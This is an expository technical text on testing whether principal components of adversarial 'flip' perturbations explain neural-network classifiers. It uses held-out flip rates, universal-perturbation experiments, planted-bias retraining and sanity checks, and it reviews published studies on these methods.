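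However, the directions in which the data vary most are not always the meaningful ones. The thesis gives an example in which the first feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other features are random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Only a change along the first feature is meaningful, but the data vary far more along the others. In the invented lender example, earning more and owing less is also a meaningful change, even though 95% of it lies along the data's direction of lower variance. A low share along the leading components is therefore a reason to inspect a component further, not proof that it is adversarial.

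In an earlier study, *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) decomposed each image separately, applying PCA with the image's 224 rows as the data points. They then rebuilt the image from its first $k$ components and classified each version. For every image, they recorded the number of components at which the network's final answer first became stable, and the network's confidence $p$ at that point.

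They tested three ImageNet classifiers and three attacks, including DeepFool, with 100 adversarial images for each combination. The $(k, p)$ points of adversarial and ordinary images formed largely separate clusters. A simple classifier trained on these two numbers identified 94.8% of images correctly when the network and attack were the same as in training, and 93.4% on average across all combinations. Always answering "ordinary" would have been right 56% of the time, because there were 128 ordinary images for every 100 adversarial ones.

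These results concern components that differ from image to image, so they don't show where a shared flip direction lies in the data as a whole. Jere and colleagues also compared adversarial images only with ordinary images that the networks had classified correctly. An analyst could still apply their test to images altered along a flip component. If the new class appeared only after as many components as in known adversarial images, that would be evidence that the flip component is adversarial. However, an attacker who knew about the test might be able to design changes that pass it.

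## Testing components on unseen examples

A component always fits the flips it came from, because the decomposition picks the direction that captures the most of them. The analyst can test whether the component describes the classifier more generally by moving new inputs along that direction and counting how many decisions change.

### The basic test

The test has five steps:

1. Before computing any flips, divide the examples at random into an extraction set and a test set.
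2. Compute the flips and the components from the extraction set only.
3. Choose a length $L$ and classify every test input $x$ at $x + Lv$ and at $x - Lv$, where $v$ is the component.
4. Record the flip rate among the test inputs.
5. Do the same with other directions of the same length, and repeat for a range of lengths.

The two sets should not share people or near-duplicate images. An analyst who tries ten components and reports the best one also needs a third set, since the best of ten tends to look better than it is.

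Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, point out that a two-class linear classifier has a direction that flips its decision on every input, provided each input can move either way along it. If the classes are balanced, adding the same vector to every input flips only half of them. The analyst can choose the sign by the input's current class, or count an input as flipped if either sign works. The second option tests each direction twice per input, so the directions used for comparison also need to be tested with both signs.

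A step of length $L$ can't flip an input that is farther than $L$ from the boundary, so the share of test inputs whose closest flip is no longer than $L$ is an upper limit on the flip rate. If the boundary is flat, a step along a component at 60 degrees to an input's closest flip must be twice as long as that flip to reach the boundary. Plotting the flip rate against $L$, in multiples of the median flip length, makes results comparable between classifiers.

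For the invented lender, a step of 8 along the component (0.6, −0.8) raises $g$ by 40, enough to approve every refused applicant with $g$ above −40. The same step raises $g$ by 24 along income alone and by only 9.3 along the main direction in the data, (0.92, 0.40).

Each comparison direction rules out a different explanation for a high flip rate:

- Random directions show how many decisions change under any step of that size. The analyst should draw a few hundred and see where the component falls among them.
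- If the average flip does as well as the component, the decomposition has added nothing.
- If the data's own principal components do as well, the component may only describe how inputs vary.

Random directions are a weak baseline when there are many features. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given flip, which is 0.22 for 20 features but 0.0026 for the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph. A smooth or striped pattern may exceed that even if it has no connection to the classifier's flips. For images, random mixtures of the data's leading principal components are a stricter baseline.

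In tabular data, moving along a component can produce invalid values, such as a negative debt or a fractional value for occupation. The analyst has to clip or round the altered records after each step, and should do the same for the comparison directions. Small test sets also make the comparison less precise. With 200 test inputs, a flip rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

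### Removing a component from each flip

The converse test asks whether flips still work without the component. For a flip $r$, the analyst computes

$$r' = r - (r \cdot v)\,v$$

and checks whether $x + r'$ gets a new decision. Taken literally, this test is too severe, because removing almost anything from an exact flip makes it fall short.

It is more informative to measure how much longer the flip has to become. Let $c$ be the cosine between $r$ and $v$. If the boundary is flat, $r'$ covers only a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the distance to it. Lengthening $r'$ until it reaches the boundary gives a flip of length

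$$\frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}.$$

With $c = 0.6$, the new flip is 25% longer than the original. Removing a random direction in 20 features typically lengthens the flip by less than 3%. For the lender, $c = 1$, so the removal leaves nothing of the flip to lengthen.

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) show why the lengthening matters. They computed DeepFool flips for the image network AlexNet on 2,000 photographs, then shrank each altered image from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged it again. This removed fine detail, cutting the flips' average length from 64 to 53 and the flip rate from 100% to 33%. When they made the flips five times as long before resizing, still tiny compared with the images, the flip rate rose to 94%, so the detail that resizing removed was not essential to flipping the decisions.

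At 100 pixels, 42% of the unlengthened flips changed the decision, compared with 33% at 200 pixels, even though shrinking to 100 pixels removed more detail. This is probably because resizing alone changes some decisions. This kind of test therefore needs a control in which the same removal is applied to unaltered inputs.

Jetley and colleagues also tested components by keeping them instead of removing them. They applied the SVD to the stacked DeepFool flips and projected each image onto the leading singular directions. The networks could often classify the projected images well with relatively few directions, but needed many more when the directions with the smallest singular values were used first. They conclude that the directions along which a network is easiest to fool are the ones it uses to classify. This supports treating flip components as evidence of how a network makes ordinary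 decisions, at least for the networks they tested.

Another of their results is less informative. When they restricted DeepFool to each subspace, the flips were short where the subspace contained much of the images' content. Part of this pattern is automatic, because adding directions to a subspace can only increase the share of an image it contains and shorten the smallest flip available within it.

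### The CaffeNet experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the best-known held-out test of flip directions in 2016 on CaffeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from the matrix described earlier, which contains one unit-length DeepFool perturbation per validation image. Its singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors.

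They then took the first 100 singular vectors, drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space these vectors span, and added it to images that had played no part in the decomposition. The average image has a length of about 50,000, so the change was about 4% of the image. These were the flip rates at that length:

| Vector added to every image | Flip rate |
|---|---:|
| Random vector in the whole image space | 10% |
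| Random vector in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | Nearly 38% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 85% |

The universal perturbation came from an algorithm that searches for one vector that flips the classifier's decisions on as many images as possible. The vector starts at zero, and the algorithm goes through a set of 10,000 images. If the current vector fails to flip the decision on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it, and shrinks the vector to the permitted length if it is too long. It makes several passes through the set until the vector flips enough decisions. The vector for CaffeNet flipped the decisions on 85.4% of the images used in the search and 85.6% of the validation images, so it was not specific to the images used to find it.

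### What the gaps show

The 100 directions account for less than a tenth of a percent of the image space's dimensions. A random vector drawn from them flips the classifier's decision 38% of the time, compared with 10% for one drawn from the whole space. This is evidence that flips computed on some images carry information about others.

A rough calculation may explain the 38%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector must be about 20,000 long to flip the decision on a typical image, or $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the image's smallest flip. With $d$ at about 150,000, the smallest flip is about 50 long, so the test vectors, which had length 2,000, were 40 times as long. A random vector of that length from a 100-dimensional space typically extends about 200 along any given line in that space. If an image's boundary is flat and its normal lies in the space, the vector crosses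 the boundary when its component along the normal points toward the boundary and exceeds 50, which happens about 40% of the time.

The close match with 38% is partly luck, because images differ in their distance from the boundary and their normals lie only partly in the space. But the calculation suggests that the fixed sign accounts for much of the shortfall from 85%, since under the same assumptions about 80% of images would flip if each could move either way. The search algorithm also has an advantage because it optimises the flip rate directly, whereas the SVD finds the directions with the largest squared projections.

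The experiment provides little evidence about any single component. A random mixture of 100 directions has a cosine of only about 0.1 with each of them, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report a flip rate for the first singular vector alone. They did test the average image and the sum of many images' perturbations, which points the same way as the average flip. Both had much lower flip rates than the universal perturbation. They didn't test the leading principal components of the photographs, so some of the 38% flip rate could reflect patterns common to photographs in general.

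A high flip rate also doesn't mean the direction is unique. Running the search on the same images in different orders gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet, another network, and no two had a cosine above 0.1. A perturbation with a high flip rate may also work on other classifiers. One computed for VGG-19 flipped each of five other networks' decisions on more than half of the images. An analyst should therefore test a component on another model trained for the same task before treating it as specific to one model.

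Recording the new class of each flipped input also shows whether a component separates two particular classes or pushes inputs of every kind into one large class. A component with a high flip rate may do the latter, much as the perturbation on GoogLeNet sent most images to a few dominant labels.

### Directions that the flips can miss

In the 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked how far shared normals could explain universal perturbations. Suppose every input is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and all the normals lie in an $m$-dimensional space. They prove that some vector of length

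$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

flips at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the inputs, if each may move either way. Here $e$ is about 2.718. With $m = 100$, a vector 33 times as long as the flips is enough for half of the inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered this only a partial explanation, because the normals of deep networks occupy many dimensions and the guaranteed lengths are large.

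Their other explanation is that the boundaries are curved. For example, if an input is 4 units from the centre of a circular boundary of radius 5, its closest flip has length 1 and points outward. Moving at right angles to that flip crosses the circle after 3 units in either direction, whereas it would never cross a flat boundary. If many inputs have boundaries that curve like this along the same direction, one vector along it can flip most of them, even if that direction is perpendicular to every closest flip and has no weight in the flip matrix.

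They looked for such directions in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, by averaging the boundary's curvature at 100 points and taking the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions flipped the network's decisions on nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the search algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the space of normals flipped fewer.

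A flip matrix gives limited information about large changes, because the smallest flips describe the nearest part of the boundary and a vector many times longer can cross it somewhere else. To check how well components describe the nearest part, an analyst should therefore concentrate on lengths close to those of the flips. The evidence is mixed, however, on how much the space of flips differs from the space of curved directions. Jetley and colleagues found the same trends in accuracy whether they reduced images using curved directions or the singular vectors of DeepFool flips.

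### Layer Jacobians and separate classes

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used a hidden layer's Jacobian instead of the decision boundary. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in the input. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 images and searched for the vector that disturbed the layer most across all of them, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. They then tested the vectors on 50,000 images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 10 out of 255. The best vectors flipped the classifier's decision on 52% of the images for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50.

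A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher flip rate. In VGG-16, the vector from one layer had a singular value of 1,166 and flipped 52% of images, while the vector from another had a singular value of 6,283 and flipped 50%. Layers have different scales, so this comparison is weaker than one between components of a single matrix, but it is still a reason to measure flip rates directly instead of inferring them from singular values.

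In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) computed one perturbation for each class from the network's weights alone, treating the network as linear. On ImageNet networks, these perturbations flipped the decision for 34% to 51% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random ones. For VGG-16, the overall rate was 46%, but it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. An analyst should report flip rates by class, since a component can work well on average and fail completely for some groups.

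Gupta and colleagues also repeated the CaffeNet test on handwritten digits, using one half of the data for the decomposition and the other half for the test. Each row of the decomposed matrix was a one-step gradient attack rather than the smallest change that flips a decision. A random vector from the first five singular directions flipped the network's decision on 36% of new images. In a network trained to resist attacks, the singular values fell more slowly and the flip rate was 1.7%. They conclude that the resistant network's perturbations have no shared direction.

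### Why the leading directions work

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a theory that separates two reasons for a high flip rate. Inputs may be close to the boundary, or their gradients may lie mostly within the chosen subspace. The paper measures closeness by the margin, the score divided by the length of its gradient. This is the linear distance estimate described earlier.

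The eigenvalues give a guarantee about alignment. Suppose the first $k$ eigenvectors of the gradient directions account for a share $s$ of the total, and let $p$ be the share of inputs for which less than a length $\alpha$ of the unit gradient lies in their span. The squared lengths in the span average $s$. They are below $\alpha^2$ for the poorly aligned inputs and at most 1 for the rest, so

$$s \le (1 - p) + p\,\alpha^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \le \frac{1 - s}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

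With $s = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, at most 27% of inputs are poorly aligned. For smooth classifiers and small enough steps of length $L$, Dohmatob and colleagues then prove that the flip rate is at least

$$P\!\left(\text{margin} \le \tfrac{\alpha L}{2}\right) - p - \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of inputs with weak gradients. If 90% of inputs have a margin of at most $L/4$ and no gradients are weak, at least 63% can flip.

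This rate applies when each input can move along its own best vector in the subspace, so it does not predict the result of the CaffeNet test, in which every image received the same random vector. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a single direction, the top eigenvector from 1,000 examples, on a separate test set. The data were simulated inputs and handwritten 0s and 8s. The flip rate rose quickly as the vector got longer and stayed above the theoretical minimum in every case.

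The theory also suggests another explanation for Gupta and colleagues' result. Training against attacks usually moves the boundary farther from the inputs, so a vector of the same size would flip fewer images even if the gradients were equally well aligned. The singular values do fall more slowly, which suggests the gradients are less aligned, but the drop from 36% to 1.7% probably combines both effects. Scaling the vector to the typical size of the smallest change that flips each network's decisions would separate them.

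### Newer models

These image results come mostly from older convolutional networks, and their flip rates may not carry over to newer models. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies that found limitations in applying universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations still occupy a few dominant directions, and reconstructs them from the top 20% of their singular values. Reconstructing perturbations is a weaker test than moving new images along a shared component.

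A closer repetition uses transformers for a different task. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, studied networks that correct errors in transmitted messages. They collected gradients from 50 batches of signals, took the first principal component and added it to every test signal at a thousandth of the signal's length. For one network and code, at the lowest noise level tested, these were the failure rates:

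| Change to the signal | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---:|
| None | 1 in 2,200 |
| Random vector | 1 in 1,700 |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 1 in 360 |
| First principal component | 1 in 150 |

Here the component did more damage than the optimised perturbation, as it did for both networks and all four codes at the two higher noise levels. On new data, one component alone also did more damage than random noise of equal size. This doesn't show that PCA finds the most damaging direction, because the search for the optimised perturbation may have stopped too early. The rows given to PCA were gradients at the inputs, not the smallest changes that flip a decision.

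Lei and colleagues also show that PCA maximises a lower bound on the average increase in loss. Let $q_i$ be the gradient of the loss at input $i$, and let $\beta$ limit how quickly the gradient can change. A step of signed length $a$ along a unit vector $v$ raises the loss by at least $a\,(v \cdot q_i) - \beta a^2/2$. With the best $a$ for each input, this bound becomes $(v \cdot q_i)^2/(2\beta)$, and the top eigenvector of the uncentred matrix maximises its average over the inputs. The sign and length of the best step can vary between inputs, which is another reason to try both signs when testing a component.

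### Stability under resampling

A component can pass a flip test and still have unreliable loadings. To check the loadings, the analyst can randomly resample the flips in the matrix with replacement, keeping the total number the same, and recompute the components. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much each component's direction varies. A component's sign is arbitrary, so the analyst should compare directions by the absolute value of their cosine. If one person contributed several flips, those flips are not independent, so the analyst should resample people instead of individual flips.

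Components with similar eigenvalues can rotate between samples even when the space they span is stable. Principal angles measure how much that space changes. To compute them, the analyst puts the components from one sample into the columns of a matrix $V$ and those from the other into the columns of $W$. The singular values of $V^{\top}W$ are the cosines of the angles.

Suppose two halves of a set of flips with three features give these leading pairs of components:

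$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.768 \\ 0.8 & 0.576 \\ 0 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first components are 53 degrees apart, too far for their loadings to be interpreted separately. The two planes nearly coincide, since the singular values of $V^{\top}W$ are 1 and 0.96, which correspond to angles of 0 and 16 degrees. The 0-degree angle is guaranteed because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so only the 16-degree angle is evidence of stability. Two random planes would be within 16 degrees of each other only 4% of the time.

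This test therefore also needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made such a comparison in 2017 when they measured the principal angles between the curved directions of two CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest angles were far smaller than those between random subspaces, which suggests that the networks shared some directions.

Lei and colleagues give a formula for how many examples guarantee a stable first component. For rows of length at most 1 and $d$ features, the angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true components satisfies

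$$\sin\theta \le \frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\eta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \eta$, where $N$ is the number of rows and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. With 20 features, a gap of 0.2 and 95% probability, guaranteeing an angle below 30 degrees takes about 23,600 flips. Far fewer will often be enough in practice, and resampling gives a more realistic estimate. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the gap quadruples the number of flips needed.

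Resampling reveals only the errors that vary from sample to sample. A poor choice of units or a solver that always errs in the same direction will produce the same misleading component in every sample. Resampling also leaves the network fixed, so checking whether the component depends on what the network has learned requires tests that alter the network.

### Evidence of meaning

Universal perturbations flip a network's decisions on most images, work on new images and often transfer between networks, yet they are almost invisible in a photograph. A component could likewise do well on every test above without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. Jetley and colleagues describe their class directions as "devoid of a clear semantic link" to the classes. In one example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

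To show that a component has a meaning, the analyst needs evidence that describing it helps people predict how the classifier treats inputs that were not used to find it. One person can look at inputs altered along the component and describe the change in words. Other people, who see only the description, then predict which new inputs the classifier will treat differently. If they do no better than people given a description of a random direction, the component's description has not helped them predict the classifier's behavior.

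A good name also lets people predict the effect of changes made in other ways. Someone who knows that the invented lender weighs 3 of debt against 4 of income can predict that an applicant who earns 4 more and owes 3 more will get the same decision. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their perturbations work by adding false edges to images. If they are right, hand-drawn edge patterns should also flip more decisions than other patterns of the same size.

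## Testing by planting a bias and retraining

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary trained network depends on, so the analyst can't check its components against a known answer. One solution is to train a network to depend on a chosen feature. If the components describe the network, that feature should gain a large loading when the analyst introduces the dependence and lose it when the dependence is removed. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary published two experiments that come close to this, although they presented both mainly as ways to repair a model.

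### Age in the credit-default data

The network for predicting credit card default had 28 inputs and an accuracy of 81.8%. Pivoted QR of its flip matrix ranked two past bill amounts highest and age lowest, and no flip changed a person's age appreciably. Yousefzadeh then ran the experiment in five steps:

1. Remove 70% of the people under 35 from the training set, and leave the test set as it was. About 52% of both sets had been under 35.
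2. Train a new network. Its test accuracy was 80.83%, age rose to third in the pivoted QR order, and the principal components showed that being younger counted against a prediction of no default.
3. Select the people labelled "default" whose closest flip point was older than they were, and the people labelled "no default" whose closest flip point was younger.
4. Add those flip points to the training set, each with the label of the person it came from, and train again.
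5. Recompute the flips. Age was now 11th and no longer prominent in the first component, and accuracy was 80.9%.

Step 4 works against the dependence on age. If a 25-year-old who defaulted has a flip point at age 31, the new record describes a 31-year-old who also defaulted, so the network learns that being 31 is not enough to avoid default.

The rise to third place is the more convincing half of the result, because age had been last. Yousefzadeh also notes that Spangher and colleagues had found a similar bias after under-sampling young people for a logistic regression. But under-sampling is an indirect way to plant a dependence. If young people were removed without regard to their labels, the default rate among people of any given age and finances stayed the same, so the removal created no new relationship between age and default for the network to learn. It did shrink the training set by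 36% and reduce the share of people under 35 to about 25%. Removing the same number of people at random would show how much of the rise came from having less data.

The fall to 11th place is weaker evidence, because flip points were used both to repair the network and to measure the repair. Retraining on flip points that changed age should make the new flips change age less, whether or not the network uses age less overall. Suppose a linear classifier gives age a weight of 3 and bills a weight of 4, so age has a loading of 0.6. If retraining raises the weight on bills to 10 and leaves age at 3, the loading on age falls to 0.29, but ten more years of age still change the score by the same amount. A feature can also fall in the pivoted QR order just because its changes have become easier to predict from those of other features.

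Yousefzadeh reports only one network at each stage, so variation between training runs could account for some of the movement in the rankings. If retraining ranked the 28 inputs at random, age would land in the top three 11% of the time and in 11th place or lower 64% of the time. Real retraining is probably less erratic than that, but the experiment doesn't measure the variation between runs.

The difference in accuracy, 0.07 percentage points, is too small to matter. It amounts to about two people if the test set is a tenth of the data, or 3,000 people. Yousefzadeh concludes that the repair altered the model only with respect to age, but similar accuracy can't establish that, because two networks with these accuracies could disagree on up to 38% of people. Comparing their decisions person by person would show whether the conclusion is right.

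### Mexico in the Adult data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary chose Mexico for their other experiment because people born there were the most likely to have a flip point with a different country of birth. For everyone born in Mexico whose flip point had a different country, they computed a new flip point with the country held fixed. They added these points to the training set with the original labels and trained a new network. Mexico had a large loading in the old network's first component but did not appear in the new network's first ten components. Accuracy on the 16,281 test records rose by 0.05 percentage points, or about eight records.

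It is hard to see why the repair should have worked, though it appears to have succeeded completely. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for people with more than 10 years of education, or more than 12 if they were born in Mexico. A low earner born in Mexico with 9 years of education has a constrained flip point at 12 years. Adding a Mexican-born low earner with 12 years of education to the training data pushes the requirement for people born in Mexico above 12, which makes the country matter more. About 82% of the people selected had low incomes, so most of the added records would have this effect. In the credit study, by contrast, the added records had a changed age and an unchanged label, which teaches a network to ignore age.

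A neural network may respond in a more complicated way than this example. Mexico's disappearance may also have had little to do with the added records. Mexico was the most extreme of many countries in one network, and the most extreme case usually looks less extreme on a second attempt. Training a few more networks on the original data would have shown how often Mexico drops out of the first ten components anyway. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also don't state how small a loading had to be for them to count Mexico as absent.

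Neither experiment measures how often the method reports a dependence that isn't there. Such false alarms are common among other explanation methods.

### False alarms in planted-signal tests

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals (a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in photographs of dogs and in X-rays of hands and knees. Each signal was added only to training images of one class. To check that a network had learned to use a signal, they added it to test images that the network had put in other classes, and measured the share that it now put in the signal's class. They counted a network as reliant if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check doesn't involve the explanations, so they can be compared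 with its results.

They then showed tagged images to both kinds of network and measured how closely each explanation resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means identical, and two random images score well below 0.1. These are the scores for two methods that highlight influential pixels:

| Images | Method | Networks that use the tag | Networks that don't |
|---|---|---:|---:|
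| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that both methods highlight the tag almost as strongly in networks that don't use it as in networks that do, and for gradients on dog photographs slightly more strongly. An analyst who looked only at the networks that use the tag would miss this and conclude that both methods work. Flip components could have the same problem, for instance if a feature's units give it a large loading in every network.

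Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about possible planted signals didn't conclusively reject the networks that relied on them, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only participants using a method that measures dependence on named concepts conclusively rejected these networks. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about planted signals, even unknown ones. The findings are compatible, since people may miss information that a statistical comparison can extract.

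### A stronger test for flip components

For tabular data, an analyst can plant a feature whose ideal effect is known exactly. The analyst adds a column of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other. The numbers follow a bell curve and depend on nothing but the class. The logarithm of the odds between the classes then gains the term

$$\log\frac{e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+\mu)^2/2}} = 2\mu x,$$

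where $x$ is the value in the new column. An ideal classifier therefore gives the column a weight of $2\mu$. If the boundary is flat and the weights on the other features have a combined length of $W$, the planted column's loading should be

$$\frac{2\mu}{\sqrt{W^2 + 4\mu^2}}.$$

With $W = 2$, the loading is 0.10 for $\mu = 0.1$, 0.45 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.71 for $\mu = 1$. Testing several strengths shows whether the component tracks the size of the dependence as well as its presence. Unlike under-sampling, this method leaves the original records unchanged.

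A full test could proceed as follows:

1. Add several random columns to the data. In some copies of the dataset, a colleague ties one or two of them to the label at different strengths without telling the auditor which.
2. Keep control copies in which none of the columns is tied to the label.
3. Train many networks on each copy from different random starting weights.
4. Measure each network's dependence on every added column by shuffling that column among held-out records and counting the decisions that change.
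5. The auditor computes flips and components for every network and names the columns it appears to use, applying a cut-off chosen on separate control networks.
6. Compare the auditor's answers with the measurements from step 4, and report both the detection rate at each strength and the false-alarm rate.
7. Shuffle the planted columns in the training data, retrain, and check that their loadings fall to the level of the controls.

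Step 7 removes the dependence without using flips, so a drop in the loading can't be a side effect of the repair method. At least one planted column should matter only for a small group of people, because unconstrained flips missed the effect of race that Yousefzadeh found by holding education fixed. Another should be correlated with an original feature, to test whether the component's loading appears on the wrong one of the two.

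The test needs many control networks. If none of 20 controls produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 controls, that limit falls to 5%. Computing 1,000 flips for each of 60 networks would take about 5.5 hours on one laptop at the standard solvers' speed on the Adult data, or 150 hours with the homotopy method.

### Randomised weights and labels

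A check that takes less work is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two versions for methods that highlight influential pixels. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in a single layer at a time. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, so it fits the training set but does no better than guessing on new images.

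Gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, so it can't be explaining what the network learned. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input, which keeps the object's outline visible, so their maps still looked right after randomisation. But the signs of the values had become unrelated to those in the original maps, which the researchers could see only by comparing the numbers.

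To apply the check to flips, the analyst recomputes the flip matrix for the altered network and takes the absolute cosine between the old and new first components. With 20 features, a value near 0.2 is typical of random directions and means little of the original component remains. The absolute value should apply only to the final cosine, because taking it for each loading first would hide the sign changes that exposed the problem in the image tests.

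Comparing the trained classifier with a randomly weighted one can reveal the effects of units. For example, an analyst might divide one of a linear classifier's 20 features by a scale ten times as large as the others before searching for flips. After conversion back to the original units, that feature's entry in each flip would be 100 times as large, relative to the rest, as it would be with equal scales. With random weights, the feature's loading would exceed 0.9 in about nine draws out of ten, so the trained and random classifiers would usually have nearly the same component.

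Even an untrained network has preferred directions. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) draws many sets of random weights for one architecture, computes the gradient at the same input for each, and uses PCA to obtain an ordered set of directions. These directions come from the architecture alone, so the analyst should compare the trained network's component with those of many randomised networks. Training on shuffled labels doesn't remove all structure either. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the principal components of such a network's weights come to align with those of the data. If the same components appear after training on shuffled labels, they may describe how the inputs vary instead of how the classes differ.

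The component may also change for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so the noise could change an explanation. Flips may also be harder to find, because an untrained network may put almost every input in one class, leaving no nearby boundary for the solver to find. Passing the check therefore rules out a component that ignores the network, but it doesn't show that the loadings are correct.

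### Networks with the same accuracy

Planting a feature tests whether a component describes one network. Many readers want to know which features matter for a task in general, such as predicting income. This requires different networks trained on the same data to rely on the same features, and recent evidence suggests they may not.

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied classifiers made of two parts. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear classifier, the head, assigns the embedding to a class. They kept the encoders fixed and trained only the heads. For each test example, they moved the embedding towards the second most likely class in small steps, up to a fixed distance and number of steps, and recorded the share of decisions that changed. In each dataset, they then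 compared the two encoders with the closest accuracy, averaging over five training runs:

| Dataset | Encoders | Gap in accuracy | Gap in flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple shapes | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Film posters and plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

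These gaps may partly reflect differences in how spread out the encoders' embeddings are. All encoders in a dataset had the same distance limit, which may allow a large change relative to one encoder's spread and a small change relative to another's.

Retraining only the head avoids this problem because the embeddings stay the same. The heads differed only in their random starting weights, yet the flip rate varied by up to 0.59. That was for one combination of encoders on the film posters and plots, where accuracy varied by 0.02. For BERT on film reviews, the flip rate varied by 0.33 with no visible difference in accuracy. For ViT on chest X-rays, the flip rate varied by only 0.06.

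Some of this variation may come from the search. For a linear head, each step adds a fixed multiple of the target class's weight vector to the embedding. Doubling all the head's weights and offsets would double the length of each step without changing any decision, so the search could reach boundaries that were previously beyond its step limit. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed broadly stable when they allowed more steps, so the step limit is unlikely to explain all of the variation. They also found that stronger regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, changed the average distance to the boundary but barely changed accuracy, and that flip rates were lower where the boundary was farther away.

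The study measured how often and how far embeddings had to move, but not the directions of the flips, so it doesn't show that components differ between equally accurate networks. It also doesn't show what happens when the encoder and head train together. It does show that equally accurate networks can have different boundaries, which weakens the case for treating the credit and Adult results as facts about borrowers or incomes.

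An analyst who wants to make a claim about the data should train perhaps 20 networks from different starting weights, compute the first component of each, and report how closely the components agree. If a feature has a large loading in only 4 of the 20 networks, its prominence depends on the training run. A large loading in all 20 is a more general finding, but it still depends on the architecture and units the networks share.

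### Agreement with an interpretable model

For the FICO data, Yousefzadeh instead points to agreement between the flip results and Chen and colleagues' interpretable model, which was designed so that people can inspect its workings directly. Yousefzadeh names two features that are influential in both.

Two matches are weak evidence. For flips from bad to good risk, the pivoted QR and PCA lists together contain seven of the network's 20 features. If Chen and colleagues' list contained five of those 20, we would expect 1.75 matches by chance. There may be further matches. A proper comparison would rank all the features in both models and report the correlation.

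Even close agreement would be limited evidence that the explanation is correct. Both models learned from the same credit records, so they may use the same strong predictors, and a method that only picked out features correlated with the label would also agree with the interpretable model. Worse, this comparison penalises a correct explanation of a faulty network. If someone planted a dependence on age in the neural network but not in the interpretable model, a component that revealed this dependence would disagree with the interpretable model.

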